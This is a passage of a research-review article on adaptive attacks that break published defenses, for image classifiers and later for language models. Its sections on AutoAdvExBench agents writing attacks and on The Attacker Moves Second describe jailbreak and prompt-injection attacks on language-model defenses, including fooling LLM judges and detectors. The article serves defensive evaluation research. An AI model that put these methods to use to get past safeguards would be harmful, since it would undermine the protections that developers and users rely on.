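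A recording of an expert breaking a defense outside the thirteen gives some idea of where the time goes. *Realtime Screen Recording of Breaking a Defense to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, September 2020) shows the whole session, keystroke by keystroke, from first opening the code to the final attack. The target was a detector that Shan, Wenger and colleagues were about to present at the security conference CCS. It plants "trapdoors" in a model to lure attacks into a pattern that the detector can recognize.

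The recording reports progress as the detector's AUC, the probability that the detector scores a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Time | Stage | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 26 minutes | Setting up the code | |
| 26 to 59 minutes | Writing ordinary PGD and checking that it matches the published result | |
| 59 to 72 minutes | Adjusting the loss and its settings | 0.40 |
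| 74 to 116 minutes | Splitting the loss into two modes | 0.25 |
| 125 to 142 minutes | Tuning, and running the attack for longer | 0.017 |

Carlini first reproduced the published result, and an hour passed before he tried to improve on the published attack. Reproducing the result shows that the attacker's code works, so a later drop in accuracy can be attributed to the new attack rather than to a bug. The first break then took 13 minutes, and making it nearly complete took another 70. Midway through the session, it helped to target either the classifier or the detector, depending on which one the image already fooled. The loss that succeeded against Asymmetrical Adversarial Training has a similar structure.

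The blog post calls the result a complete break, but the accompanying paper is titled *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (Carlini, 2020). Carlini adds that the defense's authors had amended it to counter the attack. The two and a half hours were therefore spent on one version of the defense, with source code that its authors had supplied.

Carlini concluded from the session that people greatly overestimate how hard it is to break published defenses, and that the work is often mechanical. Years later, in an interview for Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*, Carlini said that breaking a more recent image-classifier defense took an hour or two. Carlini went through a long mental list of earlier breaks and looked for the one that matched. The defense's softmax had saturated and the gradients were zero, the same fault that had allowed defensive distillation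 to be broken in 2016.

These times come from an unusually practiced attacker. Carlini also told Cognitive Revolution that papers with Carlini as a co-author had probably broken more image-classifier defenses than all other papers together. Someone without that experience has to work out from scratch how to recognize a saturated softmax from a model's behavior. In February 2020, Carlini wrote that a proper evaluation is truly difficult, especially for machine-learning researchers who are not used to thinking like attackers. The two statements are compatible if the difficulty lies mostly in recognizing the fault and very little in exploiting it. The thirteen breaks mostly support this, since the final attacks are short and the accounts of how the attackers found them are long.

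### One rule and six themes

Tramèr and colleagues drew one general rule and six narrower themes from their attacks. The rule, T0, is to strive for simplicity by starting as close as possible to plain gradient descent and adding something only when the simpler attack fails. They marked each defense with the themes it illustrates. Ensemble Diversity and Mixup Inference have one mark each, while ME-Net, Temporal Dependency and Turning a Weakness into a Strength have four each. The table gives the number of defenses marked for each theme and some clear examples.

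| Theme | Meaning | Defenses marked | Clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1: Attack the full defense | Include every component, or a close stand-in, when computing gradients | 7 | Robust Sparse Fourier Transform, Mixup Inference |
| T2: Target the important parts | Find the one or two components whose failure is enough | 6 | Generative Classifiers |
| T3: Adapt the objective | Replace the goal with one that is easier to optimize | 6 | The Odds are Odd, Generative Classifiers |
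| T4: Use a consistent loss | Make sure that a higher loss always means a stronger attack | 5 | Asymmetrical Adversarial Training |
| T5: Try different optimizers | Choose a suitable algorithm, and enough steps and repetitions | 5 | k-Winners-Take-All, Ensemble Diversity |
| T6: Train against a strong attack | Use a strong adaptive attack in adversarial training as well as in testing | 3 | k-Winners-Take-All, ME-Net |

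The first two themes, attacking the whole defense and attacking only its most important part, suit different defenses. If gradients pass through the whole defense, leaving a part out only discards information, as the original tests of Robust Sparse Fourier Transform did. If the defense combines many parts with their own losses, an attack on the whole has to balance all of those losses, and it may be enough to attack the part that decides the outcome. Tramèr and colleagues suggest testing each component separately, because one of them is often weak and combining broken components rarely helps. For defenses that make random choices, they suggest getting an attack to work with the randomness fixed before adding EOT.

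T3 covers feature adversaries and multi-targeted attacks. Both make the search for an adversarial example much easier but also restrict it, since the best example may not resemble any particular image.

A useful test for T4 is to imagine an optimizer that always finds the input with the highest possible loss and ask whether that input would fool the defense. T5 covers cases where the loss is sensible but the search fails. For these, Tramèr and colleagues recommend BPDA only as a last resort, after attacks that don't use gradients. They say BPDA and EOT are the methods that researchers most often copy from earlier attacks without asking why they worked there.

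The natural check for T6 is to run the same strong attack on the combined defense and on a network with adversarial training alone. Both k-Winners-Take-All and ME-Net would have failed this check.

### Faults and remedies

Themes T4 (a loss that doesn't measure success) and T6 (a training attack that is too weak) describe faults in the original work, while T0, T2 and T3 mostly give advice on building a better attack. T1 (leaving out a component) and T5 (taking too few steps) do both, because each fault has an obvious remedy. The marks therefore don't measure how often each mistake occurred. A defense can be marked for T3 because the attackers used a feature adversary on it, even if its authors made no such mistake.

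The original evaluations had several kinds of faults. Those of k-Winners-Take-All, Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy and Error-Correcting Codes used nearly useless gradients. Robust Sparse Fourier Transform, Mixup Inference and ME-Net were tested with attacks that ignored the defense or its randomness. The attacks on four image detectors optimized a poor objective. The attack on Ensemble Diversity ran for too few steps, the one on EMPIR used a poor substitute for the defense's vote, and the evaluation of Temporal Dependency probably had an error in its code.

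The faults were more varied than Carlini's blog post suggests. He argues that every defense failed in basically the same way as earlier ones, by making gradient descent difficult, even though the papers argued at length that they didn't. But the gradients of Ensemble Diversity were good enough for PGD to achieve most of the break, and the attack on The Odds are Odd optimized its loss very well, but that loss produced images the detector could recognize. The failures did resemble earlier ones in a looser sense, because nearly every fault had a precedent. In 2017, for instance, Carlini and Wagner had to rewrite a loss before they could beat a randomized detector.

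The attackers did not always follow their own themes. Their loss for EMPIR was inconsistent, which violated theme T4, but they kept it because it worked. For ME-Net they relied on BPDA and listed a gradient-free attack only as an idea, although they later advised trying such attacks first. They also say their attacks were consistently simpler than the adaptive attacks in the original papers. This is true for *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, where one search replaced four losses, but hardly for ME-Net, where they only added EOT to the original attack.

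## Can adaptive attacks be automated?

Tramèr and colleagues' key message is that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need careful tuning to the defense. Some of their methods worked on several of the thirteen defenses, but no single method would have been enough for all of them.

The claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated could mean that no fixed program can evaluate every defense, because an attack has to fit the defense. It could also mean that a person has to do the fitting. The difference hardly mattered in 2020, when only people could read a defense's code and design an attack on it. Language models have since begun to do this too, so the two versions of the claim now need separate answers.

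### Four attacks with fixed settings

AutoAttack was the obvious challenge to the claim. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein blamed poor evaluations on the lack of a test that works without tuning for each defense. Their suite runs four attacks:

- PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with a step size that adjusts itself. The step starts at twice the perturbation bound. At set checkpoints the attack halves it if progress has slowed, and continues from the best point so far.
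- The same form of PGD on a loss that ignores the scale of the logits, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that causes an error, also toward nine classes.
- The Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It tries random changes and checks the model's output scores, for up to 5,000 queries.

The suite counts the model as fooled on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds. Each run of a gradient attack takes 100 steps, and an image on which all four attacks fail goes through 1,900 gradient steps as well as the queries.

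Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 models that make no random choices. Accuracy under attack was lower than published for all but one model, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13. They wanted the suite to become the minimal test for any new defense, and didn't present it as the ultimate attack.

### How the suite did on three of the thirteen

Two NeurIPS reviewers of the paper by Tramèr and colleagues brought up AutoAttack. One expected it to break many of the thirteen defenses and counted at least four that the AutoAttack paper had also tested. The other asked whether the recurring failures could be turned into a few automated strategies, and why attacks that only query the model couldn't defeat all thirteen.

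Croce and Hein's main results cover five models from three of the thirteen papers. The table shows each model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under each attack, at a bound of about 8/255, next to the result of the 2020 study. "AT" means adversarially trained.

| Model | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, second loss | FAB | Square | Whole suite | 2020 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, AT | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 0.16% |
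| Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy | 89.5% | 0% | 0% | 35.8% | 0% | Under 0.5% |
| Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy, AT | 57.1% | 43.5% | 44.1% | 49.7% | 43.5% | Not tested |
| ME-Net | 21.5% | 24.3% | Not run | Not run | 18.2% | 13 to 15% |
| ME-Net, AT | 30.1% | 31.9% | Not run | Not run | 26.3% | 32% |

The suite did as well against Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy as the attack designed for that defense. PGD on cross-entropy hardly worked because the logits were extreme, but the loss that ignores their scale reduced accuracy to zero. The suite also tested the adversarially trained version, which Tramèr and colleagues had not tested. Pang and colleagues had claimed 55.0% accuracy for it, but the suite reduced that to 43.5%. The model from Mądry's laboratory kept 44.0% against the same suite, so the defense's new loss probably adds nothing to adversarial training.

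k-Winners-Take-All is the best evidence for the other side. FAB found no adversarial examples at all, since 79.3% is the model's clean accuracy. The Square Attack did best because it doesn't need gradients, but the whole suite still left 18.5%, where averaging over nearby points left almost nothing.

Tramèr and colleagues told the reviewers that their attack also beat AutoAttack on ME-Net. This is true of the version with standard training. On the adversarially trained version, however, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 26.3%, while their attack reduced it only to 32%. Both figures are upper limits on robust accuracy, though the two groups may not have tested exactly the same networks.

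Croce and Hein had made a slightly modified version of the suite for defenses that make random choices. It averages 20 gradients at every step (EOT) and omits FAB, because FAB's adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness makes them fail. Someone has to notice that the defense is random and choose this version.

### The defenses it could not test

Tramèr and colleagues also pointed out in their reply that AutoAttack works only on standard classifiers. It has no loss for getting past a detector, and they argued that formulating such a loss is the hard part of attacking one. AutoAttack therefore can't be used directly on the five defenses that can reject inputs, including Temporal Dependency, which also handles speech instead of images. It can't be used on Robust Sparse Fourier Transform either, because the limit there is on the number of changed pixels.

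Tramèr and colleagues said their attacks beat the suite on two of those five, Generative Classifiers and Asymmetrical Adversarial Training. They didn't explain how they applied the suite to a defense that can reject inputs, and they may have attacked the classifier alone.

Seven defenses remain, including the three in the table. AutoAttack would probably have broken Ensemble Diversity, whose original evaluation failed mainly because its attack steps were too small and too few. With its version for randomized defenses, it might also have reduced Mixup Inference's accuracy to near the 43.9% that the 2020 attack reached. EMPIR and Error-Correcting Codes look harder to break this way. EMPIR's majority vote has no useful gradient, and rescaling the outputs of Error-Correcting Codes can't restore a gradient that has already been rounded to zero. The reviewer who expected AutoAttack to break many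 of the thirteen was therefore probably right about three or four of them.

### Building a weak defense that passes

Tramèr and colleagues also described how to build a bad defense that AutoAttack can't break. The method starts with a model on which query-based attacks fail and adds a component that hides the gradients, such as a layer that rounds values. The rounding defeats PGD, and the remaining attacks already failed on the original model.

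Suppose we add a new first layer to a CIFAR-10 model by Chan and colleagues, which appears in Croce and Hein's results. The layer rounds every pixel value to the nearest of the 256 brightness levels. Ordinary image files already use these levels, so the model would classify clean images exactly as before. But the slope of a rounding function is zero almost everywhere. The first column of figures comes from Croce and Hein, and the second is an estimate.

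| Attack | Accuracy without rounding | Expected accuracy with rounding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% | 93.8% |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 2.1% | Near 94% |
| PGD, second loss | 0.5% | Near 94% |
| FAB | 58.1% | Near 94% |
| Square | 71.4% | About 71% |
| Whole suite | 0.3% | About 71% |
| PGD with BPDA | Not needed | Near 0% |

The extra layer would raise the suite's estimate from almost zero to about 71% without removing the adversarial examples. An attacker who knew about the layer could bypass it with about one line of code using BPDA.

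FAB follows gradients, so the rounding disables it too, although the reply describes both FAB and Square as query-based. The recipe therefore needs only a model that resists the Square Attack, which makes it easier to follow than Tramèr and colleagues suggested.

### What the recipe proves

The same reasoning applies to any other fixed attack, and amounts to an informal "no-free-lunch" argument. Someone who knows in advance how an attack works can remove what it relies on while leaving the model just as vulnerable. Every fixed attack that is practical to run will therefore fail against some weak defense.

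The condition about computation is necessary because trying every permitted image is also a fixed attack, and gradient masking, such as rounding, would not affect it. But each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels within the bound of 8/255, which gives around 10^3,780 images to try.

Researchers who run the same suite of attacks throughout development and keep whichever version of their defense scores best may unintentionally select for features that obstruct those attacks.

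The argument is much weaker against a program that analyzes the defense before choosing an attack, because such a program could detect the rounding and apply BPDA. A designer could then look for a defense that misleads this program too, but could also look for one that misleads a human expert with limited time. The argument shows that any evaluator with limited resources can miss something, not that people will always miss less than programs do.

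A program's successes are also easy to check. If it returns an altered image, anyone can confirm that the change stays within the bound and that the defended model misclassifies it. Even an unreliable program can therefore refute a claim of robustness. But its failure to find such an image doesn't show that the defense is robust, because it may have searched in the wrong place.

### Combining a standard test with outside attacks

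Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues created *RobustBench* as a standard benchmark meant to reflect the robustness of models as accurately as possible. As a compromise, it uses AutoAttack as the standard test and lets outside researchers contribute evaluations with adaptive attacks. This allows comparison on equal terms, and a stronger attack can still correct a score, but only if someone takes the time to attack that particular model. AutoAttack was still the benchmark's standard tool in September 2026, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

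In 2021, Yao, Bielik, Tsankov and Vechev tried to automate the adaptation. Their tool searches combinations of known components for an attack that suits each defense, instead of running the same list of attacks every time. This does some of the adapting that an expert would otherwise do, but the tool can only use components its designers included. For example, a search over step sizes and standard losses would never find the attack that defeated The Odds are Odd, which copied the logits of a real image.

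### Agents that read the code

Language models can write attacks that nobody listed in advance. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents based on such models could break published defenses without human help. Carlini and his co-author Tramèr were two of the four researchers who had ruled out automation in 2020.

They began with 612,495 preprints and narrowed them down to 211 varied defenses with public code. Most of the code wouldn't run even after several hours of work, which left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 simplified implementations that Carlini and a colleague had written to be easy to analyze, taken from a Google self-study course.

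For each defense, an agent gets the source code, a working version of the model, the perturbation bound and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions of those images. It may use any method and any number of attempts. Carlini and colleagues count the defense as broken if accuracy on the altered images is below half the clean accuracy.

This criterion is stricter than the one in the 2020 study, which had no threshold. The study's attack on Mixup Inference cut accuracy from 84.2% on clean inputs to 43.9%, which narrowly misses the halfway mark of 42.1%. Even an agent that evaluated every defense perfectly would score below 100%, because some of the 51 defenses are fairly robust and the agent would be marked as having failed on them. Two adversarially trained models in the benchmark, TRADES and one that uses pre-training, kept 53% and 55% accuracy under AutoAttack, well over half of their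 clean accuracy.

General-purpose coding agents did very badly at first, so Carlini and colleagues built an agent that works through four steps. The table shows the number of real implementations, out of 51, for which it completed each step using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the March 2025 version.

| Step | Implementations completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defense in a standard format | 31 |
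| Compute gradients through it | 22 |
| Carry out a one-step attack | 13 |
| Carry out a full PGD attack | 11 |

Half of the 40 failures occurred at the first step, getting the defense to run in a standard format, so they are weak evidence of the agent's skill at designing attacks. Old software caused much of the trouble. Sixteen defenses used the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, and no model broke any of them. The models kept calling functions that this version doesn't have.

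Some of the later failures are closer to what Tramèr and colleagues had in mind. When a defense's gradients didn't help the attack, the agent never worked out how to fix them. In one case it replaced a non-differentiable part with an invented gradient that added up the pixel values. This has the form of BPDA, but the substitute does not resemble the part it replaces.

### The 2025 scores

The final version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), presented at the ICML conference in July 2025, reports better results. The best ensemble of agents broke 87% of the simplified defenses and 37% of the real ones.

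| Attacker | Simplified code | Real code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two single models are almost equal on the simplified code, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defenses. The simplified implementations contain the same kinds of defense, so most of the remaining difficulty probably lay in handling messy research code. These figures are for models from 2024 and 2025, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do, particularly since so many failures came from ordinary programming problems.

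The attacks were cheap, averaging from $0.51 per defense with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $3.74 with OpenAI's o1 in the March version. At the lower price, attacking all 75 implementations cost about $38, or roughly $1.50 for each one broken. The ensemble must have cost more, since it combined several agents. Even so, running such an agent costs very little compared with days of expert work on each of the thirteen defenses, and a researcher could easily afford it before submitting a paper.

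### Six of the thirteen, five years later

Six of the thirteen defenses are in the benchmark. In the March version, the agents broke two of them:

| Defense | Clean accuracy | Lowest accuracy under attack | Broken? |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | 85.0% | 2.0% | Yes |
| Mixup Inference, three implementations | 90% or more | At most 32.5% | Yes |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | 49.1% | 36.4% | No |
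| Error-Correcting Codes | 89.0% | 62.9% | No |
| EMPIR | 73.9% | Almost unchanged | No |
| Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy | 94.0% | No working attack | No |

These results aren't directly comparable with those of 2020. Carlini and colleagues caution that they may have used simplified versions or poor settings for some defenses, so breaking a defense in the benchmark doesn't definitively break the original. For k-Winners-Take-All, the clean accuracy matches that of neither of the two models described in the original paper.

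In the last row, no agent in the March version produced a working attack on the defense, although AutoAttack, a fixed suite of attacks, had reduced its accuracy to 0% in 2020. An agent would have done better by getting the model running and launching AutoAttack. Fixed suites are still useful because an adaptive attacker, human or automated, can run one first and then work on the defenses that survive.

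All six defenses had public breaks, with code, that the language models might have seen in training. This could make an agent look better at designing attacks than it is. Carlini and colleagues doubted that it had mattered much, because the success rates were low and giving a model the paper that described the attack didn't significantly improve its results. The four unbroken defenses in the table support this view, since agents that could recall and use the 2020 attacks should have broken those too.

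That reassurance applies to the models they tested. A more capable model could make much better use of an attack described in its training data, so a high score on these defenses today would be harder to interpret. Defenses published after a model's training data ends would make a cleaner test, and Carlini and colleagues proposed updating the benchmark with new ones for this reason.

### Automated research as a minimum test

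In *Claudini* (2026), a more recent paper on attacking language models, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues report that AI agents developed attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. They propose making such automated research the minimum test of any defense. Croce and Hein had wanted AutoAttack to be the minimum test, but it runs the same four attacks every time. The new proposal would also require a search for better attacks.

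This is strong evidence that adaptive attacks can be developed by more than just people, but weaker evidence that people are no longer needed. In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*, which describes breaks of twelve language-model defenses, noted that human experts still routinely succeeded where automated attacks had failed.

Automated tests also vary in strength across settings. *AutoDojo* (2026) introduced a test for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. A language model uses a few queries to adapt the hidden instructions to the defense. Some of the ten defenses tested still gave protection, especially those that rely on the design of the whole system.

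Four months later, *APEX* (2026) proposed another defense for AI agents and reported trying AutoDojo against it in one setting. AutoDojo succeeded only slightly more often than the existing attacks it was supposed to improve on. The researchers left this setting out of their reported stress tests, rather than presenting it as proof that their defense withstands an adaptive attack, because AutoDojo had added too little pressure to reveal much about robustness.

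## How was the study received, and were its lessons followed?

Three people reviewed the paper by Tramèr and colleagues for NeurIPS 2020. They initially found it clear and useful, but questioned its choice of defenses, its relation to AutoAttack and how much of it was new. After a written reply and several rounds of discussion, they agreed that the paper had "its value although being not perfect", and the conference accepted it.

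One reviewer, a security researcher, thought the term "white-box" was too vague about what the attacker could see and do in each case, and asked for a list of what the attacker can obtain, such as gradients, output scores, labels or training data. Readers could then judge an attack's strength by how little access it needs. The reviewer also cited *Beware the Black-Box* for the claim that an attacker who sees only labels is in some ways more powerful than one who can only compute gradients.

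In their reply to the NeurIPS reviewers, Tramèr and his co-authors apologized for the gap. They explained that all thirteen defenses assume an attacker with full access to the model's parameters, and that every attack kept to the original perturbation bounds. Some of their attacks used methods that don't need gradients, but only to get around gradient masking. This settles most of the objection, since an attacker with the whole model can compute labels, scores and gradients. They didn't address access to training data, although attacks that copy a real image's logits or features need at least a few images from other classes.

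One reviewer had counted the paper's lack of new techniques as a weakness. Tramèr and his co-authors replied that it was a strength, because new techniques would have implied that researchers still lacked the tools to test defenses properly. They wrote that the fault was "methodological rather than technical". If so, the same mistakes would probably continue after 2020, even though all the tools needed to avoid them were public.

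### What happened to the thirteen papers

Before submitting their study, Tramèr and colleagues wrote to all thirteen teams and offered code or adversarial examples so that each team could check the results. By their account, twelve teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and one didn't reply.

Breaking a defense rarely leads to a correction of the original paper. In the August 2020 talk, Tramèr counted about 40 publicly broken defenses. One of the original papers had been retracted, and another had been amended.

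Sen and colleagues posted their EMPIR paper online in April 2020, two months after the break appeared. In the abstract, they still report that EMPIR raises average accuracy under attack by 15.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, and they don't mention the break. They may have posted the version that ICLR had already accepted.

The study may have had more influence on new papers. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) describes it as a set of guidelines for attacking any defense before release, and credits this "high bar" with greatly reducing the number of poor defenses that gain attention. This reduction is hard to measure, because nobody knows how many weak defenses researchers broke themselves and never published. But weak defenses continued to pass peer review.

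### Nine defenses that adapt to each input

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-examined nine defenses of a newer kind. These defenses run a fresh optimization for each input, either to clean it up or to adjust the network itself, whereas an ordinary network applies the same fixed weights to every input. None of the six researchers had worked on the 2020 study, so their results help test whether others could also break published defenses.

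The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, except in the second row, where ε = 2/255. The last column compares the computation the same network needs to classify an image with and without the defense.

| Venue | What the defense adjusts | Reported | Re-evaluated | Same network, no defense | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Network | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| ICLR | Network | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
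| Preprint | Input | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| AAAI | Input | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| ICLR | Input | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Preprint | Input | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| ICML workshop | Input | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| ICCV | Input | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| ICML | Input | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

All nine papers had overestimated how robust their defenses were. Four defenses made an already robust network slightly less robust, and a fifth made no difference. k-Winners-Take-All and ME-Net had also reduced robustness in this way in 2020. The other four improved networks that had little or no robustness. The best of them gained 33.7 percentage points, but it took 176 times as much computation and was still less robust than an ordinary adversarially trained network.

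The original evaluation of the defense in the first row used a good attack, AutoAttack, but was a poor test. It ran AutoAttack on the underlying adversarially trained network, then tried the resulting images on the defended version. AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it fails, and it had failed on 53.9% of the images, so most of the "attacked" images were unaltered. When Croce and colleagues repeated this test, the defense's accuracy was 60.9%. They then pushed every image as far as they could toward an error on the underlying network and tried those images on the defended version, and accuracy fell to 52.2%.

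Several of the 2020 faults reappear in a new form in defenses that optimize while classifying. BPDA's usual stand-in, a function that returns its input unchanged, poorly approximates a cleaning step of many rounds of optimization. Every attack on such defenses also requires a lot of computation. RobustBench excludes them because a standardized test may not measure them accurately.

### Sabre, broken four times

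In 2024, IEEE S&P, a leading computer-security conference, accepted a defense called Sabre, which processes each input before an adversarially trained network classifies it. The Sabre paper reported that the defense was three times as robust as the best existing method, cutting the success rate of attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) reduced Sabre's accuracy under attack to zero by changing one line of the evaluation code.

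The Sabre paper's figures should have raised suspicion. Sabre appeared to keep about 93% accuracy at ε = 0.5, which is impossible, and two of the thirteen defenses had shown the same warning sign. On a set of speech recordings, Sabre's accuracy rose from 83.6% without an attack to 95.7% under 20 steps of PGD. GPT-4 identified both problems when Carlini gave it the 2019 checklist and pictures of these results.

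The original evaluation used BPDA although Sabre's processing step already had a usable gradient. BPDA discarded that gradient and replaced it with a much worse one. Tramèr and colleagues had warned in 2020 that researchers copy this tool without asking why it worked before. Sabre's authors then revised their code three times, and Carlini broke each revision:

| Version | Why PGD failed | Change to the attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
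|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unnecessary BPDA | Remove BPDA | 0% |
| First revision | Faulty rounding, with gradients that point the wrong way | Add BPDA | 0% |
| Second revision | Rounding to eight levels, with zero gradients | Skip the rounding during the attack | 0% |
| Third revision | Following the gradient raises accuracy | Step in the opposite direction | 4% |

Carlini got the result for the first revision by training a model with the published code, because no trained model had been supplied. When a Sabre model was released on May 27, 2024, along with further code changes, Carlini broke the new version the same day.

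The revisions also made it unclear which defense the published results described. According to Carlini, the authors first said that rounding was necessary and that they had accidentally left it out of the released code. They later removed it and said the version without rounding matched the original experiments. But when Carlini ran their standard test on that version, accuracy was 100%, not the 93% in the paper.

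The Sabre paper said the defense was almost as robust against adaptive attacks as against weak ones. Its developers told Carlini they meant that AutoAttack did no better than PGD. They had not designed an attack for Sabre, and said they did not intend it to resist future attacks. They had also compared Sabre with ME-Net, a similar defense, without mentioning that ME-Net had been broken, though they told Carlini they knew. The attack on ME-Net would have been an obvious starting point for testing Sabre.

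### Recognizable gradients and expensive ones

Ensemble Everything Everywhere gave a better argument for its defense. It showed that altering an image without limit to make the model classify it as a cat produced catlike features. Many robust models behave this way, and such images also suggest that an attacker can follow the gradients. The 2020 attackers had found the same behavior persuasive in Asymmetrical Adversarial Training. But Zhang and colleagues reduced the defense's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 47.9% to 13.8%, a drop similar to the one on CIFAR-10. They concluded that a model can have recognizable gradients and very little robustness, and pointed out that ME-Net had already shown this.

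They also tested the original attack, using a method proposed by Zimmermann and colleagues. The method retrains a classifier's last layer so that every image has an adversarial example within the permitted bound. If an attack fails to find one, the attack must be at fault. The original attack found one only 60% of the time. Running this test before the defense was published could have revealed the problem.

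A second group had independently attacked the same defense using a version of PGD with an adjustable step size. Its attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 13.8%, compared with 11.3% for the first group's attack. Zhang and colleagues' report combines the two evaluations. The similar results make a large further drop less likely, although both attacks relied on averaging over the randomness and replacing the defense's unusual voting rule.

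Some defenses are hard to test because they need so much computation. DiffPure takes dozens of steps to clean an image, and storing everything needed for an exact gradient can exceed a computer's memory. *ADBM* (2024) describes three attempts to get around this. The original DiffPure evaluation used an approximate gradient that later researchers found to be flawed. One group replaced it with a better but still inexact approximation. Another computed the full gradient with a slower method that needs less memory, but took too few attack steps or averaged over too few random draws.

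*ADBM* proposes a rival to DiffPure, so its authors had an interest in showing that DiffPure was weaker than believed. But their criticism is plausible, because too little averaging was also the main fault in the original test of ME-Net.

### Twelve defenses for language models

By 2025, much of the research on attacks and defenses had moved from image classifiers to language models. The two main threats to these models are prompt injections and jailbreaks. In a jailbreak, users try to make a model produce content its developer forbids.

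In October 2025, Milad Nasr and thirteen colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, published *The Attacker Moves Second*, which in effect repeated the 2020 study for these threats. They chose twelve recent defenses covering a wide range of techniques. For each, they picked the attack they thought most likely to work from four families: gradient methods, reinforcement learning, automated search, and manual attacks by people. They ran the attacks with a lot of computation and checked the successes by hand.

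| Kind of defense | Number tested | Success rate of the new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions added to the prompt | 3 | Over 95% |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| A separate detector | 4 | Over 90% for three, 71% for the fourth |
| A check that relies on a secret | 2 | 95% for one, every attempt for the other |

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. For two of the defenses, the fixed attacks in a standard benchmark succeeded about 1% and 2% of the time, while the new attacks succeeded over 95% of the time. As in 2020, the attackers picked the defenses by hand and tested them in different ways, so the rates can't be used to rank the defenses or to estimate what share of all published defenses would fail.

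One of the defenses that relied on a secret provides a rare measurement of how much an attacker gains from knowing a defense's design. A general automated search that used no information about the defense succeeded 76% of the time. Full knowledge of the paper and the code raised this to 95%. Keeping the design secret would therefore have given little protection.

As a group, people were more successful than the automated search. More than 500 entered an online competition, and at least one of them succeeded on every scenario used for comparison, while the search succeeded on 69%. Because the human result counts the best attempt from a large crowd, it doesn't show that a typical person beats the search.

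Nasr and colleagues called adaptive evaluation in this field "strictly worse" than it had been in adversarial machine learning a decade earlier. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with Tramèr's count for 2017, when none of the ten detectors had been tested against an adaptive attack. It makes more sense as a criticism of the tests that researchers did run. Even an oblivious attack on an image classifier computed a new change for every image, whereas many language-model defenses were tested only against a fixed list of texts that had worked on earlier models, or against a general-purpose attack that used little computation.

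### Harder to define and harder to test

Carelessness is only part of the explanation. Rando, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) that the problems themselves had become harder. Carlini and Tramèr were again among the authors.

Researchers can state the problem of attacking an image classifier in one sentence: change each pixel by at most 8/255 and make the label wrong. For a language model, they usually place no limit on the input, and they may disagree about whether an output is harmful. It can even be unclear whether an input is an attack or ordinary use. For example, if a model repeats harmful text that the user just typed, that is not much of a weakness.

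Attacks are also harder to find for language models. Pixel values can change gradually, so an attacker can rely on gradients to guide the search, but text consists of separate words and symbols, and no attack on text is as dependable as PGD is on images. A failed automated attack is therefore even weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image classifier.

The results are also hard to measure. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an output is harmful, and attacks can fool that judge too. A defense that used the same judge to block harmful outputs would get a perfect score, even if it let through every harmful output the judge missed. A model that refuses every request would also look perfectly safe, so researchers have to measure usefulness as well, and there is no single agreed test for it. Companies may also update their models without notice,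 which makes results hard to reproduce.

Rando and colleagues acknowledge that others see this differently. Some researchers think jailbreaks are conceptually simpler than adversarial images, because a language model only has to avoid certain behavior, whatever the context, while an image classifier has to give the right answer for every class. Others accept the difficulty as a consequence of working on real security problems instead of artificial ones.

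These difficulties affect claims that a defense is robust more than claims that it is broken. Someone can inspect a successful attack and confirm, for example, that an AI agent sent an email it should not have. Showing that no such attack exists requires a clear definition of all possible attacks. Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers say whether they are studying a real threat or trying to advance scientific understanding. Researchers with the second aim should, in their view, choose narrow and precisely defined problems, such as the earlier problem of defending against ℓp-bounded changes to images.

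### Adaptive attacks in recent papers

Researchers still cite the 2020 study, though not always for its main message. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) places it in a "persistent cycle" of new defenses and new attacks that break them, and summarizes it as showing that similar adaptive strategies broke all thirteen defenses. Tramèr and colleagues, however, had stressed that no single strategy would have been enough for all of them.

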